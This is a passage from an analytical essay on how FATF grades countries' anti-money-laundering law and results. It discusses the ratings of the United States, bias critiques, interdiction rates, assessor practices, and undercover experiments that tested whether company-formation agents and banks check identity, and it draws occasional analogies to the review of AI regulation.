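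On this record, the grade for results looks like the better guide to what investigators could find out. But FATF never graded results while companies were filing, so it is unclear whether the register would have worked if the government had kept it. An evaluation early in 2025 might have found that the 15 million reports were honest and that the police used them every day, or that nobody had checked them.

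The "low" grade has some support from outside FATF. In May 2026, *Corporate Transparency*, a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, told the Treasury to address the gaps in ownership information caused by the wider exemptions. GAO also noted that companies' filings with the states may name officers or managers who are not the real owners. Separately, the OECD found the United States only partially compliant with its duty to make ownership information available, according to *OECD Asks US To Fix Beneficial Ownership Transparency* (Pinner, 2026). These findings cover whether the information exists and who can get it, but they don't measure how much more money criminals launder through American companies because of these gaps.

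The rest of the American scorecard shows how much a grade depends on what it covers. The number of good legal grades returned to its 2016 level of 30, while the number of good grades for results rose from eight to nine because Immediate Outcome 3 was no longer "moderate". Immediate Outcome 4 fell from "moderate" to "low". The United States may not have changed much on either. In both years it supervised its banks well and hardly regulated its lawyers and estate agents, so grading the two sectors separately was probably enough to raise the grade for Immediate Outcome 3 and lower the grade for Immediate Outcome 4.

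Separate grades also let readers emphasise different results. The US Treasury announced in November that FATF had recognised the effectiveness of the American system. That is a fair description of nine of the eleven outcomes. PYMNTS's *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (2026) led with the weaknesses.

A regulator could exempt most developers from an AI law by rule and leave the statute untouched, as happened with the Corporate Transparency Act. A reviewer who had graded the statute on adoption would not notice, and grading results would catch the problem only at the next evaluation. It would probably help to require reviewers to reopen a legal grade whenever a government narrows which companies a law covers.

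### Littrell's ranking of 106 jurisdictions

The gap between American law and American results looks even wider when compared with other countries' gaps. Littrell (2021), in *Biases in National AML Risk Assessments*, converted the fourth-round grades available in April 2021 for 106 jurisdictions to numbers from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), then squared them so that a "non-compliant" counts 16 times as much as a "compliant". Littrell averaged the squared numbers for each jurisdiction and ranked the averages separately for law and for results. Other ways of scoring the grades gave almost the same order. The table shows the five jurisdictions that did best on results relative to law, followed by the five that did worst.

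| Jurisdiction | Rank on law (of 106) | Rank on results (of 106) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 77 | 4 |
| Australia | 81 | 13 |
| New Zealand | 72 | 6 |
| Canada | 83 | 24 |
| Switzerland | 55 | 8 |
| Vanuatu | 9 | 102 |
| Mauritius | 10 | 82 |
| Cayman Islands | 4 | 74 |
| Iceland | 10 | 78 |
| Trinidad and Tobago | 7 | 74 |

Across all 106 countries, the correlation between rank on law and rank on results was 0.45. Squaring this gives about 0.2, so a country's rank on law accounts for about a fifth of the variation in its rank on results. One might expect a higher correlation, since the same assessors award both grades and have instructions to consider the law when they judge results.

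Richer countries ranked better on both scales, but income per person (on a logarithmic scale) correlated more strongly with results (0.61) than with law (0.48). The size of the economy correlated with results (0.57) but hardly at all with law (0.16). Small islands did badly on results whatever their population. The five small European islands and territories in the data had a median rank of 21st on law and 55th on results.

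Littrell also sorted jurisdictions by their ethnic majority, which he concedes is a rough sorting. White-majority jurisdictions had a median rank of 27 on results, and Black-majority jurisdictions had a median rank of 87. The difference on law was smaller, with median ranks of 43.5 and 71. Bermuda was the only Black-majority jurisdiction in the top half on results.

Black-majority countries are on average poorer, and several are small islands, so Littrell ran a regression on the 61 white- and Black-majority jurisdictions to separate these effects from that of racial majority. It held constant the size of the economy, income per person, small-island status, rank on law, and whether a country was one of four former colonies with white majorities (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States). A Black-majority country still ranked 22 places lower on results than an otherwise similar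 white-majority one. In the corresponding regression for law, the difference was eight places and not statistically significant.

Littrell calls this "persuasive evidence of bias for effectiveness assessments", but admits that readers could fairly accuse the paper of "data torture" for fitting so many variables to 61 cases. The paper also stresses that a racial difference in grades does not prove racism and that the grades may reflect real differences between countries. This caveat seems right, and it also weakens the claim of bias. The regression does not measure how much money criminals launder in each country or how good its investigators are. If Black-majority countries have weaker courts than their income would predict, for example because of their colonial history, the effect of those courts on the grades would appear in the regression as an effect of race.

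Littrell tries to fill the gap with figures on where wealth is held. American firms, for instance, manage 57% of the assets held by the 500 largest asset managers. That share is a good reason to care more about American controls than about Vanuatu's, but it is not evidence that American controls are worse.

Littrell worked for the Central Bank of The Bahamas, although the paper presents a personal view. The Bahamas is a small island country with a Black majority, so it belongs to two of the groups that Littrell says FATF treats too harshly. Anyone can redo the rankings from the public grades, but the interpretation deserves more caution.

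### Capacity, size and lenient assessors

The simplest explanation for Littrell's pattern is that poor countries really do fall further behind on results than on law. A small ministry can copy a good statute from another country in a few months, perhaps with a consultant's help, but training investigators who can trace funds through several countries takes years and a lot of money. Legal upgrades since the original visit probably widen the gap for places such as Vanuatu and Mauritius.

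A country's size could affect its rating even where its controls are good. Countries have to prove that their controls work, and a small island may have only a few money-laundering cases to show the assessors, while a large country can choose its best examples from hundreds. But some small jurisdictions register far more foreign companies than their own police could investigate, so a low rating for them may be fair even if their officials are excellent.

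The third possibility is that assessors are lenient towards large, rich members. They have more room for leniency in grades for results than in legal grades, because they grade results by overall judgement. Littrell adds that countries outside FATF typically learn of changes to their draft grades only after the decision. The United Kingdom is probably the best-known case of a strong scorecard that outsiders doubted. In December 2018 FATF gave it "high" on four outcomes and "substantial" on four more, including company ownership. At the time, the official register, Companies House, had no legal power to verify the names that companies filed, and Parliament did not grant it wider powers to query and reject filings until 2023. The company ownership grade may still have been right, because it also reflects what investigators can learn from banks and by using their own powers. But a small island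 with an unverified register seems unlikely to get the same benefit of the doubt.

The way FATF divides up its questions is a fourth possible explanation for some of the gap between 77th and 4th. Three of the four "non-compliant" grades that the United States received in 2016 came from the same failure to regulate lawyers, estate agents and similar businesses. Australia had the bottom grade on the same three Recommendations. Assessors could hardly give credit for legal rules that did not exist, but when they graded results, they could weigh these businesses against a much larger and better-supervised banking sector and settle on "moderate".

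The fifth round is a small test of the leniency explanation. Belgium and Austria, both rich European countries and early FATF members, have the fewest good grades for results so far. Malaysia and Singapore did much better. The United States received two "low" grades. Judging by these grades, FATF doesn't seem to be protecting its members. But the table contains no poor country and no Black-majority country, and its one small island state, Singapore, is a rich financial centre and a FATF member. The table is therefore little evidence of whether FATF is too hard on the countries Littrell had in mind.

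### Separate information or noise

The statistics are good evidence that the two grades carry separate information. Austria and Latvia have nearly identical grades on law but very different grades on results, and across 106 jurisdictions one ranking predicts little of the other. But the grades would also differ if one of them were mostly noise. If the effectiveness grades were random, their correlation with law would be even lower than 0.45. Their close relationship with income makes pure noise unlikely, but real capacity in richer jurisdictions and favouritism towards them would explain that relationship about equally well.

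The American case is more convincing than the correlations because readers can trace it to a specific fact. Investigators could not readily find out who owned a company, and an American audit office and a separate international review found similar gaps. Most of the other grades have no such outside check. A country rated "substantial" on ten outcomes may be a hard place to launder money, or it may be good at assembling evidence for assessors, and readers cannot tell which by counting grades.

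## What researchers found when they studied the method and its assessors

Some researchers have examined whether answers to FATF's questions could ever show that a country gets results. Others have interviewed assessors and read their files to learn how they reach a grade. None could check the grades against the amount of money laundering in each country, because nobody knows that amount, but their work helps explain how far a grade of "substantial" can be trusted.

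### Outputs under the name of outcomes

Ron Pol, a consultant and former lawyer who wrote a doctoral thesis on illicit finance, makes the most direct criticism of the method's logic. In *Anti-money laundering effectiveness*, Pol (2018) judged the method by the standards researchers use to evaluate public policy, and found that FATF had labelled activities and outputs as "outcomes". His article for general readers, *Ron Pol details his research*, gives the example of policing, where arrests are an output and less crime is the outcome. Pol worries that governments working towards grades that do not measure crime prevention may divert money and staff from it.

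Some of FATF's own wording supports Pol. Under FATF's methodology, the effectiveness assessment covers both the "adequacy of the implementation" of the Recommendations and the extent to which a country achieves defined outcomes. These are separate questions, because a country could carry out every Recommendation well and still have as many drug dealers buying flats as before.

The criticism applies to some of the eleven Immediate Outcomes more than others. The table places four of them on the chain from law to outcome. FATF does not sort them this way, and other readers might place them differently.

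| Immediate Outcome | Place on the chain | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The country understands its risks and coordinates its policies | Activity | A risk assessment and a plan are preparation. Neither stops anyone from laundering money |
| 3. Supervisors oversee banks, which apply controls and report suspicions | Activity and output, with some outcome | Inspections and fines are the supervisor's work, but a bank that starts turning away criminals has changed its conduct |
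| 5. Criminals cannot misuse companies, and authorities can find out who owns them | Outcome | Both halves describe what criminals and investigators are able to do |
| 7. Authorities investigate, prosecute and punish laundering | Output | Convictions are something the courts produce, whether or not laundering falls |

Under this classification, Pol is right about Immediate Outcome 7, confiscation, and the punishment of terrorist financing. But Immediate Outcome 5 describes a real change in the world. FATF's assessors treated it that way in their latest evaluation of the United States, where they examined whether, and how easily, investigators could identify the owners of companies.

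FATF's 2013 method did describe outcomes of an effective system, including a country that is "an unattractive location for criminals", penalties that "dissuade potential criminals", and a reduction in money laundering. Halliday and colleagues listed these phrases and urged FATF to make them measurable, either directly or through a defensible substitute. For bank supervision, at least, FATF has done so only partly. Only one of the six core issues is about whether supervision changed anything, and it covers banks' compliance, not how much criminal money they handle. A fairer version of Pol's charge might be that FATF describes outcomes but grades countries largely on activities and outputs.

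### The share of criminal money that authorities seize

Pol's alternative is the interdiction rate, or interception rate, which is the money that authorities seize or confiscate divided by the money that criminals make. Pol told ACC Docket, a magazine for company lawyers, that the calculation uses countries' own estimates of criminal proceeds and their police data, and called the result a "useful proxy indicator" of outcomes (*"Almost Completely Ineffective" Money Laundering Regulations*).

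The rates are tiny. In 2011 the United Nations put the worldwide rate at 0.2%, and in 2016 Europol, the EU's police agency, put the European rate at 1.1%. Pol's study of several countries found rates between 0.1% and 3.3%. New Zealand had the highest, partly because its estimate of criminal proceeds left out important kinds of crime.

The United States was not in the study, but Pol gives its numbers separately. American authorities took $4.4 billion to $4.6 billion in 2014. FATF's 2016 evaluation cited an estimate that financial crime and drugs generate $364 billion a year. By that estimate, authorities took a little over 1.2% of the proceeds. The same evaluation gave the United States one of the top two grades for confiscation. Few people who read "effective" next to "confiscation" would guess that the share was about 1%, but the grade and the rate are consistent, because a country can confiscate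 a lot by international standards and still leave criminals with nearly everything they earn.

The share does seem to be small. If the $364 billion estimate were twice the true figure, the American rate would still be only about 2.5%. For the rate to reach 10%, the true proceeds would have to be about an eighth of the estimate. Comparisons between countries are much less reliable. One government may count tax evasion as criminal income while another may not, and this alone could explain much of the gap between 0.1% and 3.3%.

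The rate is also a poor measure of prevention. Suppose criminals in a country earn $10 billion a year and the police seize $100 million, which is 1%. New controls then deter half of the crime. Criminals now earn $5 billion, the police seize $50 million, and the rate is still 1%. The rate can also rise without any change in crime, for example if parliament makes it easier to confiscate houses. Some of the seized money comes from police work that used no bank reports.

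Pol concedes much of this. The abstract of the study, *Uncomfortable truths* (2018), says that some of the data are "poorly substantiated" and that methodological inconsistencies are rife. A later paper, *Anti-money laundering* (2020), estimates that the controls affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances but adds that such findings "cannot be definitive". These caveats are hard to reconcile with Pol's suggestion that the standard model may be the least effective policy intervention anywhere.

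When Pol presents the figures, people often reply that the controls exist to stop laundering, not crime. Pol answers that laundering matters only because of the crimes behind it, and that the industry readily claims to prevent crime until somebody tests the claim. This seems right, since it would be odd to run an expensive worldwide system to stop people from disguising money if it had no effect on the crimes that produced the money.

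### Whether anyone is safer

Tom Keatinge, who directs research on financial crime at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank, makes a similar objection without using estimates. According to FATF's high-level objective, protecting the financial system will "thereby" strengthen its integrity and contribute to safety and security. In RUSI's *What's the Point of the Financial Action Task Force Standards?*, Keatinge asks how it will do so. Charities applying for grants usually have to supply a "theory of change", an account of how their work will achieve their aim, and Keatinge thinks FATF's is missing or doesn't make sense.

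FATF's evaluations do not measure whether a country or the financial system has become safer. Its April 2022 stocktake never uses the phrase "financial integrity", and it uses the word "security" only in the name of the UN Security Council. Keatinge adds that some countries with excellent overall results clearly remain central to global money laundering. He wants FATF to aim explicitly at reducing the harm that crime and terrorism do to society.

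A defender of FATF could reply that nobody can answer Keatinge's question, and some of FATF's toughest critics would agree. In 2014 Halliday's team asked whether a bad estimate of criminal proceeds was better than none, but did not settle the question. Levi, Reuter and Halliday (2018), *Can the AML/CTF systems be evaluated without better data?* (anti-money-laundering and counter-terrorist-financing), found no credible estimates of how much money criminals launder, nationally or globally, or of most of the specific harms that the controls are meant to prevent. They concluded that a reduction in laundering or these harms is not a plausible measure of success. Pol, by contrast, would use the available estimates despite their faults.

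The reply is stronger for some crimes than for others. The buyer and seller of cocaine both want to keep the sale secret, but fraud victims often know they have lost money, and researchers can survey them. Halliday and colleagues themselves made an exception for predatory crimes, which they thought researchers could measure with reasonable accuracy. A reviewer could therefore track a country's fraud losses over several years, even without knowing how much drug money passes through its banks.

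Even good crime figures would not show whether the controls had caused a fall in fraud, because researchers would also need to know how much fraud there would have been without them. Halliday and colleagues considered this too ambitious for the system as a whole and suggested studying its main components instead. For example, if a government extended reporting duties to estate agents in one region before the others, researchers could compare property purchases there with those elsewhere.

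It would also be unfair to grade a government on crime levels it doesn't control. A small country on a smuggling route can't do much about demand for cocaine elsewhere, but it can make sure that its investigators can find out who owns a company, or that its banks correct the faults inspectors find. These intermediate results follow more directly from what officials do, and assessors can see them. This looks like the best argument for FATF's approach, and it would also apply to AI. A regulator might be able to show that its findings led a developer to delay or change a release, but it could hardly show that it had prevented a catastrophe.

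The argument justifies grading intermediate results, but it doesn't show that those results reduce crime. Pol's criticism of the labels therefore still holds, because FATF still calls the grades "effectiveness". Keatinge's criticism of the missing theory also holds, because FATF still assumes that good grades lead to a safer financial system. Pol's preferred measure isn't a sound way to grade countries, but it is a useful warning about how little criminal money the authorities recover.

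### How assessors worked before they graded results

The 2014 study by Halliday and colleagues gives the closest view of assessors at work, but the assessments it examined predate the effectiveness grades. The researchers also spoke to senior FATF officials and followed the debates over the new method, but they could judge it only by its design. Their findings show what can go wrong when peers review one another, but not how often it goes wrong now.

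The researchers chose eleven countries that the IMF had assessed in the previous five years, read the reports and interviewed the assessors. The IMF then asked all eleven governments to release their confidential exchanges with the Fund. Armenia, Germany, Mauritius and the Netherlands agreed. For these four countries, the researchers read letters, answers to questionnaires and draft reports with the editors' comments, and they visited all but Armenia. Governments that agreed may have less to hide than those that refused. The researchers argue that including two rich countries in so small a sample is still useful, because if assessors struggle to find good evidence in Germany and the Netherlands, they will probably struggle more in places with weaker institutions.

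Assessors had trouble from the start because FATF had not said precisely what the controls were for. The 2013 method improved on this, but researchers found that it still left key terms open. Under Immediate Outcome 1, for example, assessors consider whether a country's risk assessment is "reasonable". They can compare the risk assessment with the actual threats in several ways, and must then decide how close a match is close enough. People still complain about the vagueness more than a decade later, including in RUSI's *I Know it When I See it*, which takes its title from an American judge's test for obscenity.

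Assessors also had little data to work with. The IMF surveyed 48 of its member countries, many of them rich, and found that only 21% had an estimate of their total criminal proceeds and only 31% had figures for the number of suspected laundering cases. Assessors relied mainly on government officials to choose which private firms and other outsiders they met. They had no sampling plan for those interviews and no systematic way to use press investigations or academic research. Halliday and colleagues found that, for suspicious transaction reports, assessors had treated the international average as best practice.

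The Council of Europe's committee, MONEYVAL, gave Cyprus relatively high ratings under the old method. When Cyprus's banks later collapsed, reports implicated money laundering in the crisis, and the illicit flows had apparently been widely known for years. The assessors may have applied the method correctly, since it did not require them to grade results. But they had visited the country, and their report still did not convey the scale of the problem.

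Assessors very often took part in only one evaluation. People in the field informally told the researchers that 80% of third-round assessors did so, a figure the study reports only in a footnote. IMF staff and country officials said one-time assessors were more likely to do less than their share of the work and to produce uneven reports. IMF staff were not neutral, since they were comparing these outsiders with themselves, but officials from the assessed countries had less reason to favor the IMF.

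Assessors' inexperience follows from peer review itself, which needs officials from other countries, most of whom have jobs to go back to. A permanent inspectorate would build up experience but lose the element of mutual review. Grading results probably makes inexperience matter more. A first-time assessor can check whether a law contains a required clause, but deciding whether a supervisor is "substantially" or "moderately" effective is harder without having seen several others. FATF now puts every assessor through a training course, which should help with the rules but can't replace having seen other supervisors. An AI review would start with the same difficulty, since no official would have assessed another country's AI regime before.

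Some assessors also complained that political concerns had sometimes overridden their professional judgements on ratings in the meetings that approve the reports. Under FATF's current rule, only a consensus can change a proposed grade, which gives assessors some protection. But Halliday and colleagues expected the new method to increase the pressure on assessors, because they now have to comment on corruption, political will and the rule of law.

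IMF staff disagreed about whether to give grades, and the study doesn't resolve the disagreement. Supporters thought grades sent a clear message. Opponents said that countries cared more about the grade than the reasons for it, and one very experienced staff member believed that closer follow-up could achieve the same without grades.

One finding clearly favours FATF's change. Officials from several countries told the researchers that they had better ways to fight money laundering than the Recommendations prescribed, but that using them would not have improved their scores. This claim is convenient for the officials, but when a method grades only prescribed measures, a country gets no credit for better ones and can satisfy the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. Grading results makes both problems less likely.

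### The new method with old data

In January 2014, Halliday and colleagues predicted that under the new method, grades for results would be lower than grades for law, because results are harder to achieve. The published ratings have followed that pattern. They also warned that fixed grades would hide progress. A country with weak courts might improve greatly in ten years and still get "moderate", the same as a country that had done nothing. They wanted FATF to record a baseline for each country so that the next assessors could measure change.

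The researchers were especially worried that if FATF pressed countries for better statistics, governments might produce numbers that looked precise but meant little. They proposed that FATF state, for each core issue, which kinds of evidence would support a conclusion and how strongly. They also suggested structured interviews, surveys, and tests in which assessors would try to open an account without the required documents, as other researchers had already done undercover.

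The team's second paper covered about the first three years of the new method's use. Levi and colleagues found that assessors had tried to collect and analyse data more systematically, but FATF had still not set up procedures that would make the evaluations informative enough. The team also read the risk assessments that five major countries had recently written about themselves. These made little use of data, although the British one was notably better than the rest.

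The authors warned that without more consistent analysis of data, people could dismiss any claim about a country's effectiveness as impressionistic or political. The later argument over bias in the ratings largely fits that warning, since neither FATF nor Littrell had an independent measure of performance that could show whether the grades were fair. The authors also noted that weak evaluations do not prove that the controls or the reviews have no effect.

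The objection about data is partly valid. FATF can't be blamed for failing to count money that criminals hide, but it could ask each country for the same few figures in every round, report them in the same way, and explain how much weight they deserve, all without estimating total laundering. Assessors could also choose some of their own interviewees. The shorter six-year cycle should help a little, because the 2018 paper found that banks and others who rate countries' risk were still relying mostly on evaluations done before the method changed.

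### What the controls and the reviews cost

Halliday and colleagues found that no international organisation had seriously tried to weigh the costs of the controls against their benefits. The IMF spent more than $300,000 on each assessment and had carried out more than 35 since 2004, or at least $10 million in total. Governments and private firms bear much larger costs. Mauritius, for example, had 25 posts in its financial intelligence unit for a population of 1.3 million. Bankers complained strongly about the expense of monitoring their customers, and private firms said they seldom learnt whether their reports had been useful. Officials answered that giving feedback would take staff away from investigations.

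The controls harm some people who have nothing to do with crime. Banks that fear penalties have closed the accounts of money transfer firms, which many Somali families depend on for help from relatives abroad. Experienced assessors also said that authoritarian rulers had used the controls to cut off their opponents' access to banks.

Later work has not filled the gap. Pol (2020) estimates that compliance costs are more than a hundred times the criminal funds recovered. As a measure of value for money, this ratio has the same fault as the interdiction rate because it omits any benefit from deterring crime. In *Anti-Money Laundering*, Judge and Kashyap (2024) used several approaches to assess the regime's performance and cost. They call the regime complicated and expensive and say it "seems far from effective", but accept that efficacy is hard to measure.

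The objection about costs still seems almost entirely valid. FATF's assessors do consider whether controls shut out legitimate customers, but none of the eleven outcomes covers whether a country could have achieved the same results for less. A government that wants a better grade therefore has good reason to add controls but little reason to drop useless ones. According to the 2014 study, heavy costs could also damage compliance itself, because a government that resents the expense may settle for the appearance of a working system.

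### A closed process and the British experiment

FATF publishes the final reports, but members debate them behind closed doors, so outsiders can't see how FATF reached the grades and find them harder to judge. Assessors have relied almost entirely on governments, regulators and regulated firms for information about how a country is doing. Researchers and charities have had a marginal role. For instance, they could comment on some draft guidance, and in 2020 FATF worked with campaign groups on a report about the illegal wildlife trade.

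One argument for secrecy is that it allows frank assessments. This is plausible for interviews, since a bank's compliance officer may speak more freely if the regulator will never read the transcript. RUSI's *Opening the Door* (2026) says there is no evidence that secrecy has helped FATF evaluate countries, though it offers little evidence that secrecy has done harm. Assessors can keep interviews confidential and still accept evidence from outsiders, since reading a researcher's submission doesn't reveal what anyone else told them. AI reviewers would have a stronger case for closed meetings, because details of dangerous capabilities could help attackers, but they could still accept outside evidence.

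According to RUSI, the United Kingdom is the first country to formally invite researchers and other independent groups into the preparation and conduct of its evaluation. In early June 2026 FATF's secretariat held a training session for them at the Treasury in London, its first for such groups in a country awaiting assessment. The secretariat explained how to submit credible evidence and gave the groups a direct channel to the assessors. RUSI praises the experiment but also has a stake in it, because it has set up a taskforce of outside experts to analyse Britain's main risks and suggest questions about effectiveness.

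Under the rules, assessors were already supposed to consult other credible sources, preferably several. Outsiders can now send them evidence without waiting for an assessor to find it or a government to arrange a meeting. This addresses one of the weaknesses Halliday's team found in the third round.

Britain is a good place to test whether outside experts' views make a difference, because experts disputed parts of the 2018 FATF evaluation in which it scored very well. RUSI's *No Rest for the Wicked* agreed with some of FATF's findings on financial intelligence and disagreed with others. It also said that the public register of people who control companies was good in theory but inaccurate in practice, and that new court orders against unexplained wealth would be largely symbolic unless the police and prosecutors got more resources. Assessors could have used judgements like these to challenge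 what the government told them.

Outside evidence may also help protect the evaluation from suspicion of bias, because FATF's president appoints the assessors and, since July 1, 2026, the president has been a British official, Giles Thomson. But Britain has opened only the gathering of evidence to outsiders, and the Plenary will still hold the final debate in private. Independent groups also have causes to promote and funders to please, so assessors will have to test their submissions as sceptically as the government's. The assessors are due to visit in June 2027, and FATF plans to adopt the report in 2028. Readers will then be able to check whether any grade rests on evidence that the British government did not supply.

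## Undercover tests of whether the rules are followed

Outsiders can also check a country's controls by posing as customers. FATF's assessors don't do this, but three political scientists, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, have done it repeatedly since about 2010. They wrote to thousands of firms to request shell companies or bank accounts, and recorded which firms asked for proof of identity. Many did not, and FATF's grades at the time barely predicted which countries those firms were in.

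A shell company has no real business but can hold property and bank accounts. In December 2009, a search in Bangkok found North Korean arms bound for Iran on a plane leased by a New Zealand shell company. New Zealand law required the company to name only one director, who could be a stand-in. The people behind the deal were still unknown when Findley, Nielson and Sharman described the case in their 2014 book.

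### Shopping for anonymous companies

The book grew out of an experiment that Findley, Nielson and Sharman first reported in 2012 in *Global Shell Games*. They sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 company-formation agents in 182 countries. These agents file the paperwork that creates a company. At the time, few company registers recorded beneficial owners, so if an agent did not keep a customer's identity documents, the police would probably have no record to find.

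The emails came from 21 invented consultants who wanted to limit their liability, pay less tax and keep their business confidential. Each asked what the company would cost and which identity documents the agent needed. In the placebo version, the consultant was a citizen of a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. In the corruption version, the consultant came from a country such as Uzbekistan and worked in government procurement. In the terrorism version, the consultant was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other versions added a sentence to the placebo email, such as one that mentioned FATF's rule or offered extra money for confidentiality.

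The researchers counted a reply as compliant if the agent asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID, and as partly compliant if the agent asked for weaker identification. The table gives the results for the international sample, which included only 63 American agents. The researchers analysed the other 1,722 American agents separately.

| Version of the email | Emails sent | No ID needed | Weaker ID | Certified ID | Refused | No reply |
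|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1,118 | 8.7% | 16.5% | 18.9% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
| Corruption | 429 | 8.9% | 14.0% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism | 425 | 5.4% | 11.1% | 15.3% | 10.1% | 58.1% |
| Mentions FATF's rule | 391 | 9.0% | 16.4% | 16.9% | 9.2% | 48.6% |
| Mentions the rule and penalties | 383 | 7.6% | 19.3% | 15.9% | 7.6% | 49.6% |
| Offers extra money | 381 | 6.0% | 17.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 49.9% |

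Across both samples, 22% of replies, counting refusals, offered a company without requiring any identification, and 48% fell short of the international standard. Among agents willing to do business, about two thirds fell short.

The authors call the agents "remarkably insensitive" to obvious risks, which seems slightly too strong, because agents were less likely to answer the corruption email than the basic one. Those who did answer were no more careful, with about 33% asking for certified identification, compared with 34% of those who answered the basic email. The authors also conclude that a significant proportion of agents will break the rules for money, but the evidence for this is mixed. Agents offered extra money asked for certified identification less often. They also offered to set up a company without identification less often, though this difference was not statistically significant.

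Telling agents about FATF's rule made no clear difference, so ignorance of the rule does not seem to be the main problem. In the American sample, the researchers falsely told some agents that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax authority, enforced the rule (Sharman, 2014). Offers with no identification fell from 11.1% to 7.6%. American agents apparently took the IRS more seriously than agents elsewhere took FATF.

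### Rich countries and tax havens

The team calculated how many agents a customer would have to approach, on average, to get an offer that required no identification. The number was 25.2 in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and 7.8 in rich countries. No agent in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas made such an offer. Britain, Australia, Canada and the United States had some of the lowest numbers.

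The American figure, 10.9, looks better than the average for rich countries only because 77% of the emails to American agents got no reply. Of the American agents who replied, 41.5% asked for no identification, compared with 16.5% in the international sample. Only 10 of the 1,722 asked for certified documents.

Poorer countries enforce the rule better than rich ones, so Findley and colleagues infer that enforcement can't be very expensive and that rich countries are unwilling to do it. Several places that regulate their agents had near-perfect records, while the United States did not regulate them at all. Tax havens had also been under heavy foreign pressure to tighten their rules. The comparison therefore gives some support to the view that international pressure works, although the countries applying the pressure did badly themselves.

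### What random assignment adds

Suppose a supervisor reports that 95% of the agents it inspected had proper identity documents on file for their customers. That figure may be too high because the inspectors visited the better agents or because the agents tidied their files beforehand. Even if neither happened, it wouldn't show whether agents check suspicious customers more carefully, because those customers may choose different agents from everyone else.

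The undercover emails avoid the second problem because the agents didn't know anyone was watching. Random assignment solves the third because the agents who got each email were alike on average in size, honesty and workload. If agents answered the terrorism email less often than the basic one, the wording was the reason. Drug trials randomly assign patients to a drug or a placebo for the same reason.

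Agents cannot be randomly assigned to places such as Jersey or Delaware, so the study's comparison between countries is an audit. It measures how agents in each place behaved but does not show whether law, culture or their usual type of customer was the cause. The team found agents through Google searches because no complete list exists, and agents without websites may behave differently.

### Comparison with FATF's grades

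*Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) compared part of the same data, covering 1,639 agents in 176 countries, with FATF's grades on three Recommendations. The grades for customer checks by banks and by other businesses, including company agents, predicted almost none of the variation in agents' conduct. The grade for company ownership was a statistically significant predictor but explained less than 4% of the variation.

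This is weaker evidence against the grades than it first appears. 158 of 162 countries had one of the two lowest grades for customer checks by non-financial businesses, and grades that hardly vary can't predict much. The sample also had only about nine agents per country, so many country scores were rough. But the ownership grades varied more and still predicted poorly.

These were grades for law, from evaluations under the old method. The comparison therefore supports FATF's decision to grade results separately, but it doesn't test the grades for results that FATF has given since. Littrell's later rankings allow a rough check. The United States, Australia and Canada, which ranked far better on results than on law, all did badly in the experiment. The Cayman Islands ranked better on law than on results, yet no agent there offered an anonymous company. The rankings cover all eleven outcomes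 and came several years after the emails, so the two measures could both be right. Still, the experiment provides the kind of independent measure that the argument about bias had lacked, and it gives some support to the small islands' complaint.

Another comparison suggests that law matters to some extent. In *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) compared the results of the first experiment with a new database of countries' financial secrecy laws. Agents tended to be more compliant in places that had stricter laws in 2010, and the laws accounted for about 17% of the variation. The comparison covered only about 20 places, and the most important exception was the United States, where agents behaved much worse than its laws would suggest.

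### Banks

Company agents are often small and lightly regulated, so one might expect banks to do better. The team next formed companies in places with different levels of risk, including New Zealand, the British Virgin Islands, Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh, along with a trust in Pakistan. They requested corporate accounts from about 5,000 banks. *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021), a conference draft, reported 3,532 replies to 15,563 emails.

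The researchers had asked 116 scholars of international political economy to predict the results. The scholars expected banks to react strongly to risk, but most of the differences were small. The Pakistani applicants and those who insisted on secrecy got fewer replies and more refusals, but the banks were no more likely to ask them for proper identification. The company's stated revenue, which ranged from $500,000 to $30 million, made no significant difference either, so greed doesn't explain the banks' behaviour well. The researchers attribute the results to the routines that large organisations follow, in which an employee with a standard reply for new corporate customers sends it to nearly everyone.

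The team's later descriptions differ in emphasis. The summary of the published article, Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Banking bad?* (2024), says that the rules "don't work", while the abstract of the replication data calls banks "moderately responsive to risk", with small effects. The second description seems fairer. Banks should identify the owner of every corporate customer, so a bank may ask everyone for the same documents in its first email and examine risky customers more closely later. Turning away a risky customer is also a response to risk. It is harder to excuse the fact that about a third of the replies that asked for identification did not specify that it had to be the owner's. A hired representative's passport might therefore have been enough.

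### Ten years later, and after an invasion

Findley and colleagues repeated the shell-company experiment in 2020 and 2021, with about 5,400 emails. Offers to set up a company without identification rose from 8.7% of emails to 10%, and requests for certified identification fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. Refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. They treat the apparent decline in compliance as tentative, because they had searched more thoroughly for agents the second time and the industry had changed. But the first round came before FATF changed its method in 2013 and the second came after, and there is no sign that agents had become more careful.

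The experiment recorded only what agents asked for, so it would have missed the main reform of those years, the spread of public ownership registers. Its results could therefore be too pessimistic about countries whose police can look up an owner. This omission matters less where nobody checks the entries, as when the British register listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven".

Another experiment shows how much conduct can change while the law stays the same. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2022), in *Testing the Effectiveness of Targeted Financial Sanctions on Russia*, wrote to agents under the names of six Russian officials on sanctions lists, changing only the middle initial. In the first round, which ended in December 2020, agents in countries whose laws banned business with these officials offered an anonymous company or account in response to 4.2% of emails from the sanctioned names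 and 4.1% of the others. The sanctioned group had only 236 emails, so the researchers could have missed a modest difference, but a working ban should have produced a large one.

The researchers repeated the test in May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The relevant law hadn't changed, but sanctioned names were far less likely to get a reply. According to a University of Texas release, *Sanctions against Russians twice as effective since Ukraine invasion, finds study* (2023), a sanctioned official needed an average of 14 emails to get an anonymous company in 2020 and about twice as many by mid-2022. Agents in countries without such laws also became more cautious, so the war seems to have mattered most. The change was larger where the laws existed, which suggests that they helped once people were paying attention. An effectiveness rating based on the 2020 results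 would have been badly out of date two years later.

### What the emails leave out

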